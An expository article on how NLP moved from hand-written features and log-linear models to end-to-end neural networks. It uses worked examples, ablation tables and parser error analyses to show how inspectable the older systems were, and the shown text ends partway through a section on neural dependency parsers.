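# From Hand-Written Features to End-to-End Neural Networks in Natural Language Processing, and the Demand for New Analysis Methods

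## Background on features, pipelines and neural networks

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds programs to analyse, translate and produce human language. Until the mid-2010s, most NLP systems applied fairly simple statistical models to properties of the text that researchers had defined by hand. Neural networks then took over. These are programs whose behaviour depends on millions, later billions, of numbers that a training procedure sets automatically. Results improved, but researchers lost several ways of finding out why a system gave a particular answer. They have since built new methods of analysis, and a common account of the field is that neural networks created the demand for them.

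### Tasks, corpora and scores

An NLP task pairs a fixed kind of input with a fixed kind of output. In practice, a task corresponds to a dataset of such pairs (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing*). Four tasks matter most for this history.

Part-of-speech tagging gives every word a grammatical label. In "the stories about well-heeled communities and developers", a tagger should label "about" as a preposition and "well-heeled" as an adjective. Tagging is difficult because many words have more than one possible label. In "about twenty people", for example, "about" is an adverb.

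Named entity recognition finds names in text and labels each one with a type, such as person or location. A name can span several words, so the labels also show which word begins the name and which words continue it.

Semantic role labelling identifies who did what to whom, and often when and where. In the sentence "The San Francisco Examiner issued a special edition yesterday", from *Semantic Role Labeling* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2023), each role is relative to the verb "issued". The newspaper is Arg0, roughly the doer; the special edition is Arg1, roughly the thing acted on; and "yesterday" has a separate role for time. The numbered roles come from PropBank, a collection of sentences labelled by people. The roles stay the same when the grammar changes. In "XYZ corporation bought the stock" and "The stock was bought by XYZ corporation", the company is the buyer both times, although it is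 the grammatical subject only in the first.

Machine translation differs from the other three because its output is a new sentence, which need not have as many words as the input.

Systems for all four tasks learn from annotated corpora, which are bodies of text in which people have marked the correct output. The most influential one in English is the Penn Treebank, which includes tagged and parsed articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. Its labels are human judgements, so they can be wrong or inconsistent. Ratnaparkhi, in *A Maximum Entropy Model for Part-Of-Speech Tagging* (1996), plotted the labels of "about" across the corpus and found that the proportions of preposition and adverb labels changed exactly where the annotator changed. Some of a tagger's apparent errors are therefore disagreements between annotators.

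A benchmark is an annotated corpus with an agreed split and scoring method. Researchers fit the system on the training part, make design choices on a development part, and report results on a held-out test part. The benchmarks were small by present standards. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (Collobert, Weston and colleagues, 2011) lists 912,344 training words for tagging (with 45 possible tags), 950,028 for semantic role labelling, and 203,621 for named entities.

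The simplest score is accuracy, the share of words with the correct label, but it can make a system look better than it is. *Feature-Rich Part-of-Speech Tagging with a Cyclic Dependency Network* (Toutanova, Klein and colleagues, 2003) presented a tagger that labelled 97.24% of the test words correctly but got every word right in only 56.34% of the sentences. Test sentences average about 24 words, so even a low error rate leaves mistakes in many of them. A version of the tagger that ignored neighbouring tags and words still reached 93.69% accuracy on the development data, because many words have only one plausible tag.

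Accuracy is an even worse guide for finding named entities, because most words are not part of a name and a program that never found one would still score well. Researchers use F1 instead. Precision (P) is the share of the system's answers that are correct, recall (R) is the share of the correct answers that the system found, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high. Suppose a text contains ten names and a system marks eight, six of them correctly. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60, and F1 is about 0.67. Translation needs different measures because a sentence can have many acceptable translations.

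### Features and the log-linear model

A feature, in the older sense, is a named property of the input that a model can assign a weight to, such as "the next word is *said*" or "the word ends in *-ing*". *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Natural Language Processing* (Berger, Della Pietra and Della Pietra, 1996) formally defines a feature as a function f(x, y) of an input x and a possible output y that equals 1 if the property holds and 0 otherwise. For example, one of Ratnaparkhi's features equals 1 when the current word ends in "-ing" and the proposed tag is the one for gerunds.

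To create such features, researchers write templates with blanks, such as "the previous word is ___ and the tag is ___", and a program fills the blanks from the training data. The features are called hand-written because a person decides which kinds of property the model can use. Ratnaparkhi's templates covered the current word, two words on either side and the two preceding tags. For words that occurred fewer than five times, he used spelling instead, with templates for prefixes and suffixes of up to four letters and for the presence of a digit, a capital or a hyphen. "Well-heeled" was one of these rare words, so the program generated four features for its prefixes, from "w" to "well", four for its suffixes, from "d" to "eled", and one for its hyphen. The final model of Toutanova and her colleagues contained 460,552 features.

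The model that most often combined these features is the log-linear model, also called a maximum entropy model. It gives each feature a weight w, adds up the weights of the features that are active for a possible label y, and turns the sums into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp( Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y) ) / Σ_y′ exp( Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y′) )

The numerator is the exponential of the total for label y. The denominator is the sum of the same quantity over all possible labels y′, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The researcher's knowledge of language enters through the feature function, which is labelled "domain knowledge here!" in the lecture slides *Log-linear models (part 1I)* (O'Connor, 2018).

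A small example with invented weights shows the arithmetic. Let a tagger choose between preposition and adverb for "about" in "the stories about". For preposition, the feature for the word "about" has weight 1.2, the feature for a preceding plural noun 0.5 and the feature for the preceding word "stories" 0.3, for a total of 2.0. For adverb the first two features have weights 0.8 and 0.2 and the third is absent, for a total of 1.0. The probability of preposition is then exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(1.0)), or 7.39 / 10.11, about 73%. (Ratnaparkhi wrote his model as a product of positive parameters. Their logarithms are the weights here, and the conditional probabilities come out the same.)

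Training looks for the weights that make the correct labels in the training data as probable as possible. Berger and his co-authors proved that this is equivalent to choosing the model with the most uniform predictions among all models that produce each feature as often, on average, as it occurs in the training data. "Maximum entropy" refers to that uniformity.

### A pipeline for semantic role labelling

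Many systems were pipelines, chains of separate programs in which each took the previous one's output as input instead of working from the words alone. Semantic role labelling had some of the longest pipelines.

In the earlier newspaper sentence, a tagger first labels each word, marking "issued" as a past-tense verb (VBD in the Penn Treebank's notation). Next, a parser groups the tagged words into a parse tree. The whole sentence (S) divides into a noun phrase (NP), "The San Francisco Examiner", and a verb phrase (VP), which contains the verb and two more noun phrases, "a special edition" and "yesterday". The system then picks out the verb and uses a classifier at every node of the tree to decide which role, if any, the node has with respect to that verb.

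The classifier works from features that a program reads off the tree. Collobert and colleagues list the standard ones, and for this sentence the main values are:

| Feature | "The San Francisco Examiner" | "a special edition" | "yesterday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of phrase | NP | NP | NP |
| Side of the verb | left | right | right |
| Syntactic path to the verb | NP↑S↓VP↓VBD | NP↑VP↓VBD | NP↑VP↓VBD |
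| Head word | Examiner | edition | yesterday |
| Voice of the sentence | active | active | active |
| Pattern of the verb phrase | VBD NP NP | VBD NP NP | VBD NP NP |

The syntactic path runs through the tree from the phrase up to the first node it shares with the verb, then down to the verb. A phrase whose path goes up to S and down through VP is a grammatical subject, and the subject of an active sentence is usually the doer. The second and third phrases agree in every row except the head word, so the classifier can distinguish the thing from the time only by the weights attached to "edition" and "yesterday".

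Real systems were more elaborate. In 2004, Pradhan and colleagues added twelve new types of feature in 25 variants, including the output of a named entity recogniser, which added another program to the pipeline. The classifier could be a log-linear model or one of several alternatives. A final step often chose the best consistent set of roles for the whole sentence. A mistake by the parser led to wrong values in the table above. To guard against this, Koomen and colleagues, whose system was the strongest in Collobert and colleagues' comparison, used six parse trees per sentence from two parsers.

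Collobert and colleagues noticed that the more complex the task, the more engineered features its best systems had. This is partly because a log-linear model only adds up the weighted contributions of its features. For example, being left of the verb suggests the doer in an active sentence but the thing acted on in a passive one. Separate weights for side and voice cannot express that reversal, so somebody has to write "left of the verb and passive" as a separate feature.

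### Neural networks

A neural network computes such combinations itself. It first looks up each word in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word. Collobert and colleagues used 50 numbers per word, while some later models use thousands. The numbers are random at first and become useful only through training.

The embeddings then pass through a series of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers x, forms weighted sums of them and applies a simple function g to each sum:

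h = g(Wx + b)

W and b hold the layer's adjustable numbers, called parameters. The function g can be as simple as limiting values to the range from −1 to 1, but without it any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear model and just as unable to combine properties. The result h is called a hidden representation because it lies between input and output and because no annotated corpus specifies what its values should be.

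The last layer of a tagger calculates one score per label and turns the scores into probabilities with the same formula as the log-linear model. This layer is in effect a log-linear model, except that its inputs are numbers from the hidden representation, which no researcher has named. Recent research on networks also uses "feature" to mean a direction in a hidden representation, which is a particular weighted combination of its numbers. Such a direction need not correspond to a property that a linguist would recognise.

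Training adjusts all the parameters together. The program runs a labelled example through the network and records the probability of the correct label. Backpropagation then works out how that probability would change if each parameter were slightly larger. It does so by the chain rule of calculus, starting from the last layer and reusing each layer's result for the layer before it. Every parameter θ moves a small step in the direction that helps:

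θ ← θ + λ · ∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θ

where λ sets the size of the step. After many repetitions over the training data the embeddings have changed along with everything else.

Translation needs more than a label per word. The usual design has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into hidden representations, and a decoder, which produces the translation one word at a time and takes its own previous words as input. Attention, which Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced for translation in 2014, lets the decoder use different source words at different steps. For each output word, the network gives every source position i a score sᵢ, converts the scores into weights aᵢ that add up to one, and gives the decoder the weighted average Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ of the hidden representations hᵢ. The Transformer, a 2017 design on which most large language models are based, uses attention throughout, including between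 the words of a single text.

Annotated corpora are too small to teach a large network much about a language. Researchers therefore pretrain the network on ordinary text, where it learns to predict the next word or restore masked words. This requires no annotation because the text already contains the correct words. Researchers can then fine-tune the network by continuing its training on a small annotated corpus, or they can rephrase the task so that the network's word predictions contain the answer. Sun and colleagues describe text classification using the second method, in which the predicted word stands for the category.

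An end-to-end network is trained as a whole to map text to the final output, without hand-designed steps in between. No separate tagger or parser supplies its input, and training adjusts every layer to reduce the error at the output. People still choose the architecture, the label set and the training text, and they may first pretrain the network on a different objective. The input may also be preprocessed. Collobert and colleagues, for example, converted words to lower case and supplied capitalisation as a separate feature, which is one reason for the "almost" in their title.

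### From rules to pretrained language models

The earliest systems followed hand-written rules. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated automatic translation of more than sixty Russian sentences into English, and rules remained the dominant approach for most of the 1980s. Statistical models spread from the end of that decade. The Penn Treebank and IBM's influential statistical translation models both appeared in 1993, and log-linear taggers followed within a few years. Researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) said that benchmarks became central to the field in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

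Neural networks were applied to language years before they became successful. Elman trained one on word sequences in 1990, and Bengio and colleagues published a neural language model with learned word representations in 2000, before feature-based systems had reached their peak. Collobert and colleagues' 2011 network was an early general challenge to those systems. Fast methods for learning embeddings came in 2013, attention in 2014 and the Transformer in 2017. Pretrained language models became the usual starting point after Google released BERT in 2018, and ChatGPT introduced them to the general public in 2022.

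These periods overlapped a good deal. Neural taggers of the mid-2010s commonly ended in a conditional random field, a log-linear model for whole sequences of tags that dates from 2001. The old tasks are still studied, but they are less prominent. *Semantic Role Labeling* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys work on that task and discusses its place alongside large language models. The August 2026 draft of the field's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), opens with a volume on large language models and leaves tagging, parsing and semantic roles to the third. The second volume has a chapter on interpretability, which is about half written.

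## How feature-based systems could be inspected, and where that failed

Each weight in a log-linear model belongs to a property that a researcher has named, so a person can look up the property and see which label it favours and how strongly. Belinkov and Glass (2018) compared neural networks with these older systems in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, a survey of research on understanding neural networks for language. They wrote that one could observe the importance of such features "in theory", but questioned in a footnote how feasible the analysis would be.

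### Reading weights and taking one decision apart

Suppose a named entity recogniser has to label the first word of "Washington said". The word could be a surname or a place name, and newspapers also use the city's name for the American government, so the verb does not determine which label is right. For simplicity, assume that "person" and "place" are the only labels. The probability then depends only on the difference between their two totals, so each feature needs only one number, its weight for "person" minus its weight for "place". The numbers here are invented.

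| Active feature | Contribution towards "person" |
|---|---|
| The next word is "said" | +1.8 |
| The word is in a list of place names | −1.2 |
| The word ends in "-ton" | −0.4 |
| The word begins with a capital | +0.1 |
| Sum | +0.3 |

A sum s gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). For a sum of 0.3, the probability is about 0.57, so the system narrowly chooses "person".

Reading weights means examining such numbers for the whole model rather than for a particular sentence. A researcher who saw that "-ton" counts against "person" could expect the system to have some trouble with "Clinton" before it had made any mistakes.

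The table breaks one decision down into the contribution of each feature. The breakdown is exact because the model only adds up the weights of its features. A reader can also use the table to work out the effect of removing a feature. Without "said", the sum is −1.5, the probability of "person" drops to about 0.18, and the label changes to "place".

Setting a weight to zero in this way is different from training a new model without the feature, because the other weights keep the values they learned alongside "said". Suppose the model also has a feature for a past-tense verb after the name, and that its weight is zero because "said" already provides the same evidence. Retraining without "said" could raise that weight, and the new model might well choose "person" again. Zeroing therefore measures how much the existing model relies on a feature. The model has to be retrained to measure how much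 accuracy depends on the feature when others can make up for its absence.

*Named Entity Recognition with a Maximum Entropy Approach* (Chieu and Ng, 2003) describes a real system of this type. The system could have a feature meaning "this word is capitalised and the next word is X" for every word X that followed a capitalised word in the training data. It also had features for typical three-letter endings, and its fuller version had features for whether a word appeared in a name list.

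Some of its other features make a decision harder to trace. One is the class the system has already given to an earlier occurrence of the same word in the document. If the system labelled "Washington" as a person in one sentence, that label becomes evidence in the next, so anyone explaining the second decision has to go back to the first. Chieu and Ng had to take this into account when choosing the processing order, and left headlines until last because they offer less context.

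The system also chose all the labels in a sentence together. It ruled out impossible sequences, such as the beginning of a person's name followed directly by the end of a place name, and took the most probable of the rest. A word could therefore receive a label that was not the most probable one for that word alone. In such a system, the contributions fully explain a word's own probabilities, but not always its final label.

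### Removing groups of features

Most published inspections examined groups of features. In an ablation, researchers remove a group, usually retrain the model, and measure how much the score changes. Chieu and Ng's named-entity recogniser had an F1 of 86.84 on the English test data without its name lists and 88.31 with them. The lists raised F1 for people (91.67 to 93.44), organisations (82.30 to 84.32) and places (89.78 to 91.12), but lowered it slightly for miscellaneous names (79.28 to 79.16), a class that ranges from film titles to sports events.

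The comparison does not isolate the effect of the name list, because Chieu and Ng had also added entries by hand to a separate list in the fuller system, of words that often end a name, such as "Inc" and "Cup". The difference of 1.47 points reflects all these changes together. When Collobert and colleagues cited the two scores eight years later, they attributed the drop to the missing name list alone.

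Even a clean ablation has a result that depends on which other features are in the model. The part-of-speech tagger of Toutanova and colleagues shows this well, because they tried its two main sources of context separately and together:

| Context available to the tagger | Accuracy on development data |
|---|---|
| None | 93.69% |
| The words on either side | 96.57% |
| The tags on either side | 96.92% |
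| Both | 97.02% |

Adding the neighbouring words to a tagger gains 2.88 percentage points if the tagger has no other context, but only 0.10 if it already has the neighbouring tags. Both figures are correct, but reporting only one would mislead readers about how much the neighbouring words matter.

The tagger in the first row, which used no context, also differed from the others in keeping all word features, however rare. The others dropped any that occurred only once or twice in training. With that stricter threshold, the tagger without context reached only 60.16%, so it needed the rare word features that taggers with context could do without.

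Researchers also looked at how a group of features affected particular mistakes. In "as far as", the Penn Treebank labels the first "as" an adverb. Toutanova and colleagues found that a tagger limited to the current word and the two preceding tags often got this wrong, because "as" is a preposition more than 80% of the time and nothing to its left gives a strong reason to choose another tag. Taggers that could use the following words and tags made the mistake much less often, so the researchers could trace it to the missing context on the right.

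A similar attempt by Ratnaparkhi failed. His tagger's most frequent error on the training data was labeling the adverb "about" as a preposition, which it did 393 times. He suspected that his features were too general, so he wrote extra ones for 29 difficult words, such as "the word is *about* and the two preceding tags are determiner and plural noun". Accuracy on the development data rose only from 96.43% to 96.49%. Errors on "that" fell from 246 to 207, but errors on "about" rose from 110 to 120.

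Either the features were still inadequate or the data were inconsistent, so he checked the annotation and found the disagreement between annotators over "about". He then trained and tested on articles from a single annotator. Accuracy was 97.04% without the special features and 97.13% with them, even though the training set was much smaller. The test articles were different too, so the rise from 96.43% is only rough evidence. But he could trace an error from the output through the features to the corpus because he knew exactly what each feature represented.

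### Putting the correct answer in place of one stage

Researchers can also test a pipeline by replacing one stage's output with the correct answer. In semantic role labelling, they can replace the parser's tree with the one human annotators drew for the same sentence and leave the rest of the system unchanged. If F1 rose from a hypothetical 78 to 88, parsing errors would account for 10 of the 22 missing points, and improving the parser would probably raise the score. The classifier may need retraining before it can make full use of correct trees, because it learned its weights from faulty ones. The test also requires correct answers for the intermediate stage, which the Penn Treebank provides for parsing.

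Kummerfeld, Hall and colleagues (2012), in *Parser Showdown at the Wall Street Corral*, carried out a substitution of this kind inside a parser. The parser had two stages. The first produced a list of likely trees for a sentence, and a second program, the reranker, used a richer set of features to choose one of them. Kummerfeld and colleagues replaced the reranker with an "oracle", which compares every tree on the list with the annotators' tree and takes the best match. The scores are F1 over the phrases in the tree:

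| Trees on the list | F1 with the reranker | F1 with the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.56 | 92.59 |
| 10 | 92.16 | 95.66 |
| 100 | 92.08 | 97.54 |
| 1,000 | 92.07 | 98.30 |

With 1,000 trees per sentence, the first stage nearly always produced a very good one. The lists accounted for only 1.70 of the points lost, and the reranker's choices accounted for another 6.23. Extending the lists beyond the first five or ten trees barely helped the reranker.

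The oracle's score is an unrealistic target because a longer list can only raise it, while giving the reranker more wrong trees to reject. The results for short lists are more useful. With only two trees to choose from, the oracle's advantage over the reranker in avoiding errors was much larger for prepositional phrase attachment than for other kinds of error. Kummerfeld and colleagues took this as a sign that the reranker lacked the features for that decision, which is specific enough for a developer to act on.

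### Sorting the errors of parsers

Most of Kummerfeld and colleagues' study concerned the errors themselves. Researchers had long compared parsers by a single F1 score, which doesn't show what kinds of mistakes remain. Counting wrong phrases by type is not much better, because one mistake can produce several wrong phrases. In the sentence "He was named chief executive officer of Applied in 1986", a parser attached "in 1986" to "Applied" instead of "named". That one mistake produced seven errors in the tree: four extra phrases and three missing ones.

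Their program works backwards from such damage. It moves, adds and deletes parts of the parser's tree until it matches the correct tree as closely as possible, and gives each repair a linguistic label. For the most accurate of the thirteen parsers and variants in the study, the most common error was attaching prepositional phrases in the wrong place, which happened 846 times and produced 1,455 wrong phrases. The 209 errors with "and" and other conjunctions produced 557 wrong phrases, which is more per error.

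This method needs only the parser's output and the correct trees, not features or weights. One of the thirteen parsers estimated its probabilities with a neural network. So researchers did not lose this kind of error analysis when hand-written features disappeared.

An earlier study, *Characterizing the Errors of Data-Driven Dependency Parsing Models* (McDonald and Nivre, 2007), did rely on knowledge of how the systems worked. It compared two dependency parsers, programs that link each word to the word it modifies. On data from 13 languages, the parsers were almost equally accurate, giving 80.83% and 80.75% of words the correct link and label.

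The two programs reached those scores in very different ways. MSTParser searched almost exhaustively for the best-scoring tree, but to keep the search manageable, its features could refer to only one or two links at a time. MaltParser built the tree one step at a time, taking whichever option looked best. Its features could refer to everything it had built so far, but an early mistake could lead to others.

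McDonald and Nivre expected MaltParser to do well on short links, which it makes early, and badly on long ones, and their results confirmed this. MaltParser was also better at identifying subjects, while MSTParser was more precise near the top of the tree, where the main verb is. For one type of link involving conjunctions, MSTParser was ahead by almost 20 percentage points. The parsers' errors differed enough that an oracle choosing the better of the two trees for each sentence would have reached 84.5%, and one that could combine links from both trees would have reached 86.9%.

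MSTParser unexpectedly handled adjectives better than MaltParser. Adjectives usually have short links and sit far from the top of the tree, which should have favored MaltParser. McDonald and Nivre knew the features and search procedure of both systems, but said they could not explain the difference. Four years later, in the introduction to *Analyzing and Integrating Dependency Parsers*, McDonald and Nivre (2011) listed how to use error analysis to build better parsers among the most important questions in the field.

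### When features overlap

The most serious problem with reading weights is that different sets of weights can give the same predictions. Suppose the recogniser in the Washington example has a second feature, "the next word is a verb of speaking", based on a hand-written list of such verbs. Suppose also that "said" is the only verb on the list that occurs in the training data. The two features are then always active together in that data, so only the sum of their weights affects the predictions there. Weights of 0.9 and 0.9 add up to the original 1.8, and so do weights of 3.0 and −1.2.

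From the second pair of weights, a reader would conclude that "said" is overwhelming evidence for a person and that verbs of speaking in general are evidence against one. In the first pair, each feature looks weaker than the list of place names, which has a weight of −1.2, although together they outweigh it. The training data give no reason to prefer either reading.

The other techniques are also unreliable. If a researcher sets the weight of "said" to zero, the probability of "person" falls from 0.57 to about 0.35 in the first model and to about 0.06 in the second. If the researcher retrains without "said", the other feature can take over the full combined weight of 1.8 and the predictions stay the same, so an ablation table would list "said" as useless.

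The two sets of weights give the same predictions on the training data but can differ on new text. In "Washington announced", only the second feature is active, assuming that "announced" is on the list and has no feature of its own. The first model then gives "person" a probability of about 0.35, and the second gives it about 0.06.

In practice the training procedure often determines how the weight is split. Toutanova and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the square of each weight. The squares of 0.9 and 0.9 sum to 1.62, and those of 3.0 and −1.2 to 10.44, so the penalty favours the even split. They used it because it improved accuracy, from 96.54% to 97.10% on the development data for a model with 292,649 features. It also makes the weights less erratic. But because the even split comes from the penalty, it is not evidence that the two properties matter equally.

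The penalty also has a stronger effect on rare features than on common ones, as Toutanova and colleagues point out, so the trained model relies less on features for individual words and more on general ones such as spelling. Ratnaparkhi trained his tagger without a penalty and discarded most features that occurred fewer than ten times. A feature's weight therefore depends on such decisions as well as on the language in the corpus.

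Two features that always occur together are an extreme case, but the templates produced many features that overlapped. Whenever the feature for the ending "-eled" was active in Ratnaparkhi's tagger, so were those for the three shorter endings, and each could have its own weight for the same tag. Ratnaparkhi considered the model's tolerance of such overlap an advantage. Simpler methods multiplied probabilities as if the sources of information were independent, an assumption that became less plausible the more they overlapped. The log-linear model did not assume independence, so researchers could add any feature that seemed promising. Doing so improved accuracy but made individual weights hard to interpret.

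### Large feature sets, kernels and combined systems

Some feature-based systems were hard to read simply because of their size. The final tagger of Toutanova and colleagues had roughly one feature for every two words of training text, and a person who spent one second on each weight would need 128 hours. Most of these were features for specific words. A tagger that used only the current word and some spelling features had 6,501 features. Adding the words on either side, with the same threshold for rare features, raised the number to 239,767.

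Each feature was still intelligible, but nobody could understand the whole model by reading its features one at a time. Larger models also tended to be more accurate. In one comparison, the tagger reached 96.93% accuracy when it kept only the common-word features that occurred at least six times, and 96.97% when it kept those that occurred at least twice. The small gain came from adding features that occurred only two to five times, which had the least evidence behind them.

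Support vector machines (SVMs), the example in Belinkov and Glass's footnote, raise a different difficulty. In its usual form, an SVM for two labels keeps some of its training examples, the support vectors, and scores a new input x by comparing it with each of them:

s(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

Here xᵢ is a support vector, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), αᵢ is its learned importance and b is a constant. The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. If K just counts the active features they share, the sum can be rearranged into one weight per feature, and the model is as readable as a log-linear one.

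Suppose instead that K squares that count. The formula is then equivalent to a model with a weight for every pair of features, so nobody has to write combinations such as "left of the verb and passive" by hand. But 100,000 features form about five billion pairs, and the program never calculates their individual weights. Instead, it stores a set of training examples with a number attached to each, which does little to explain why it labeled "Washington" a place.

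SVMs were common among the best systems. One won the 2000 contest in chunking, the task of dividing a sentence into short noun and verb phrases, and another labelled parts of speech with 97.16% accuracy in 2004. According to Collobert and colleagues, SVMs in language processing often had a linear kernel, which is readable, so the problem affected only some of them.

Combined systems were also harder to explain because a feature could be the output of another system. The system by Florian and colleagues that won the 2003 named-entity contest, ahead of Chieu and Ng, combined several types of classifier and reached an F1 of 88.76. Its features included the output of two other entity recognisers, trained on richer data. A person can read a feature such as "another recogniser labels this word a person", but has to inspect the other recogniser to know why the feature was active. The best chunking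 result that Collobert and colleagues list also came from a combined system, in which several classifiers voted on the answer. In part-of-speech tagging, however, the single log-linear model of Toutanova and colleagues slightly outperformed the best-known combination of taggers, which reached 97.16%.

The "Washington" decision can be broken down because a single model made it by adding up weights. Many of the systems that led the benchmarks were more complicated, so it would be wrong to compare neural networks with earlier systems as if all the good ones had been transparent.

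### What researchers published

The tagging and entity recognition papers discussed here also suggest that reading weights was not a normal part of reporting results. Ratnaparkhi, Toutanova and colleagues, and Chieu and Ng all describe their features in detail and report their systems' accuracy with and without certain groups of features. Ratnaparkhi also lists the most frequent errors. None of the three papers includes a table of learned weights.

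Three papers are too few to show how common this was in the field, but there is a plausible reason for it. Researchers competing in contests and on benchmarks had to show that a new feature improved the score, which an ablation measures directly and a table of weights does not. With hundreds of thousands of weights, they would also have had to justify which ones they chose to report.

Researchers may have looked at weights during development without reporting it. Toutanova and colleagues mention that analysing errors on unknown words gave them the idea for several new features. The most useful of these marked capitalised words that had "Co.", "Inc." or a similar company ending within the next three words. They report the idea and its success but little of the search that led to it, and weight reading could have gone unrecorded in the same way. On the published evidence, "in theory" is a fair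 description of weight reading, but it would be too dismissive of ablation and error analysis, which researchers did use to improve their systems.

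## How neural networks replaced hand-written features

In 2011 Collobert and colleagues used one network design for tagging, chunking, named entity recognition and semantic role labelling, and left out nearly all the features that researchers had developed for those tasks. They did not dispute that such features raised scores, but objected that researchers found them by intuition, then trial and error, and had to start again for every new task. Many features were also the output of other programs, which had to run first. They also thought that tuning features to one benchmark taught researchers little about understanding language in general, because no single benchmark covers much of language.

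### From a word to a label

Their tagger starts from a dictionary of the 100,000 most common words in the *Wall Street Journal*. Each word's index points to its embedding of 50 numbers in a lookup table. All other words share one entry, "RARE". To keep the dictionary small, the program first converts words to lower case and replaces digits with "NUMBER", so "PS1" and "PS2" become the same word. A second table restores some of the lost information by storing five numbers for each pattern of capitals, such as all capitals or an initial capital.

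To label a word, the network takes that word and the two words on each side. Each word is represented by 55 numbers, so the input has 275. A hidden layer computes 300 weighted sums of these numbers and limits each sum to the range from −1 to 1, and a last layer computes 45 scores, one per tag. About 5 million of the tagger's parameters are in the word table, compared with fewer than 100,000 in the layers above it. This is a weakness because many words occur only a few times in the annotated corpus, so there is little data for learning their 50 numbers in the table.

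A five-word window is too narrow for semantic role labelling, where the verb can be far from the word being labelled. For this task, the network applies the same hidden layer to the window around every word, which gives a list of 300 numbers per word. It then compares these lists across the sentence and keeps the highest value in each of the 300 positions, so the next layer receives 300 numbers regardless of the sentence's length.

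To identify the verb and the word being labeled, the input also includes every word's distance from each. When the network labels "edition" in "The San Francisco Examiner issued a special edition yesterday", the word "a" has a distance of +1 from "issued" and −2 from "edition". The network receives only the words and these distances, without a syntactic path or phrase type.

Labels also depend on each other. The network therefore learns a score A for every pair of neighbouring labels and adds it to the score f for each label at its position:

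score(y₁ … y_T) = Σₜ ( A(yₜ₋₁, yₜ) + fₜ(yₜ) )

The program searches for the sequence with the highest total score. The model is a conditional random field whose word scores come from a neural network instead of weighted features. Training on whole sequences instead of separate words raised F1 for role labelling from 55.40 to 70.99, but hardly changed tagging accuracy (96.31% to 96.37%).

### What unlabelled text contributed

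Collobert and colleagues compared their networks with strong feature-based systems on all four tasks. The scores are accuracy for tagging and F1 for the rest:

| System | Tagging | Chunking | Named entities | Semantic roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based benchmark | 97.24 | 94.29 | 89.31 | 77.92 |
| Plain network | 96.37 | 90.33 | 81.47 | 70.99 |
| With embeddings from unlabelled text | 97.20 | 93.63 | 88.67 | 74.15 |
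| With standard features added back | 97.29 | 94.32 | 89.59 | 76.06 |

The plain network performed worse on every task, and its word embeddings were poor. In the version trained to label semantic roles, the words closest to "France" included "persuade" and "blackstock".

The researchers then trained a separate network on about 852 million words from Wikipedia and the Reuters news agency to give a score f to windows of 11 words. Each training step compared a real window x with a copy x′ whose middle word had been replaced by a random one. Training reduced max(0, 1 − f(x) + f(x′)), which is zero when the real window scores at least 1 higher than the copy. After about seven weeks, they copied the embeddings into the lookup tables of the four task networks and trained those networks as before. In embeddings from the first four weeks, the closest words to "France" were already "Austria", "Belgium"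 and "Germany". A network trained on examples of "Austria" labelled as a place can then give "Belgium" a similar score, even if the annotated corpus has few examples of "Belgium".

These embeddings closed 92% of the gap to the benchmark in named entity recognition but only 46% in semantic role labelling. Unlabelled text could make up for most of the missing features in the simpler tasks, but it was a much weaker substitute for a parser.

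Collobert and colleagues put some features back in a section titled "The Temptation". They gave the tagger the last two letters of each word, the chunker part-of-speech tags, the entity recogniser a list of 8,000 names, and the role labeller phrase labels from a parse tree. With these features, the networks beat the benchmark on three tasks by small margins. The chunker's average F1 over ten training runs with different random starting values was 94.17, below the benchmark, and the 94.32 in the table equals its best run. Collobert and colleagues also left some stronger systems out of the comparison, including a chunker with an F1 of 95.23, because they wanted to compare against well-established systems that did not rely on extra labelled data.

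The result for semantic roles understates the network's performance, because the benchmark system used six parse trees and the network used only one. When both used the same single tree, the network scored 75.42 on the development data and the benchmark system scored 74.76.

Another experiment tested the hidden layer by removing its nonlinear function. With fixed embeddings and the usual extra features, the network scored 86.64 on named entities without the function and 88.79 with it. However, according to *Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition with Cross-Lingual, Character-Level Neural Conditional Random Fields* (2024), Wang and Manning found in 2013 that a nonlinear model had no advantage when its input was a large set of discrete features. The gain seems to have come from combining hidden layers with embeddings.

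The networks were also much faster. Collobert and colleagues' tagger processed the test set in 4 seconds, compared with 64 for Toutanova and colleagues' tagger, and their role labeller took 51 seconds, compared with 6,253 for the benchmark system. They acknowledged the obvious criticism that researchers would be replacing hard-won expertise in features with equally hard-won expertise in training networks. They replied that features for one task do not carry over to others, but conceded that their networks drew heavily on earlier work on specific tasks.

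Wang, Qian and colleagues (2015), in *A Unified Tagging Solution*, went further and used only word forms and capitalisation for tagging, chunking and named entity recognition. They also had a practical reason, since each set of discrete features would have needed a very large input layer. They kept one restriction on the output, ruling out any pair of neighbouring labels that never occurred in the training data. Without pretrained embeddings, this restriction raised F1 for named entities from 80.85 to 82.52.

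### Parsers without combined features

Dependency parsers had a stronger practical reason to change, because they spent most of their time computing features. A parser like MaltParser keeps a stack of words in progress and a buffer of words still to come. At each step it either moves the next word onto the stack or links the top two words on the stack and removes the dependent one. In "He has good control", once "has" and "good" are on the stack, the parser should move "control" there too, so that it can link "good" to "control".

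Feature-based parsers chose each step using templates that combined up to three items, such as the tags of the top two words on the stack and of the next word in the buffer. Chen and Manning (2014), in *A Fast and Accurate Dependency Parser using Neural Networks*, measured how much these combinations mattered. A parser with a typical set of templates linked 88.0% of words correctly, compared with 82.7% without the three-word templates and 76.9% with single-word templates alone. But computing the features took more than 95% of the parsing time in their experiments, and almost all the common template sets omitted the combination of the top word on the stack with the second word in the buffer.

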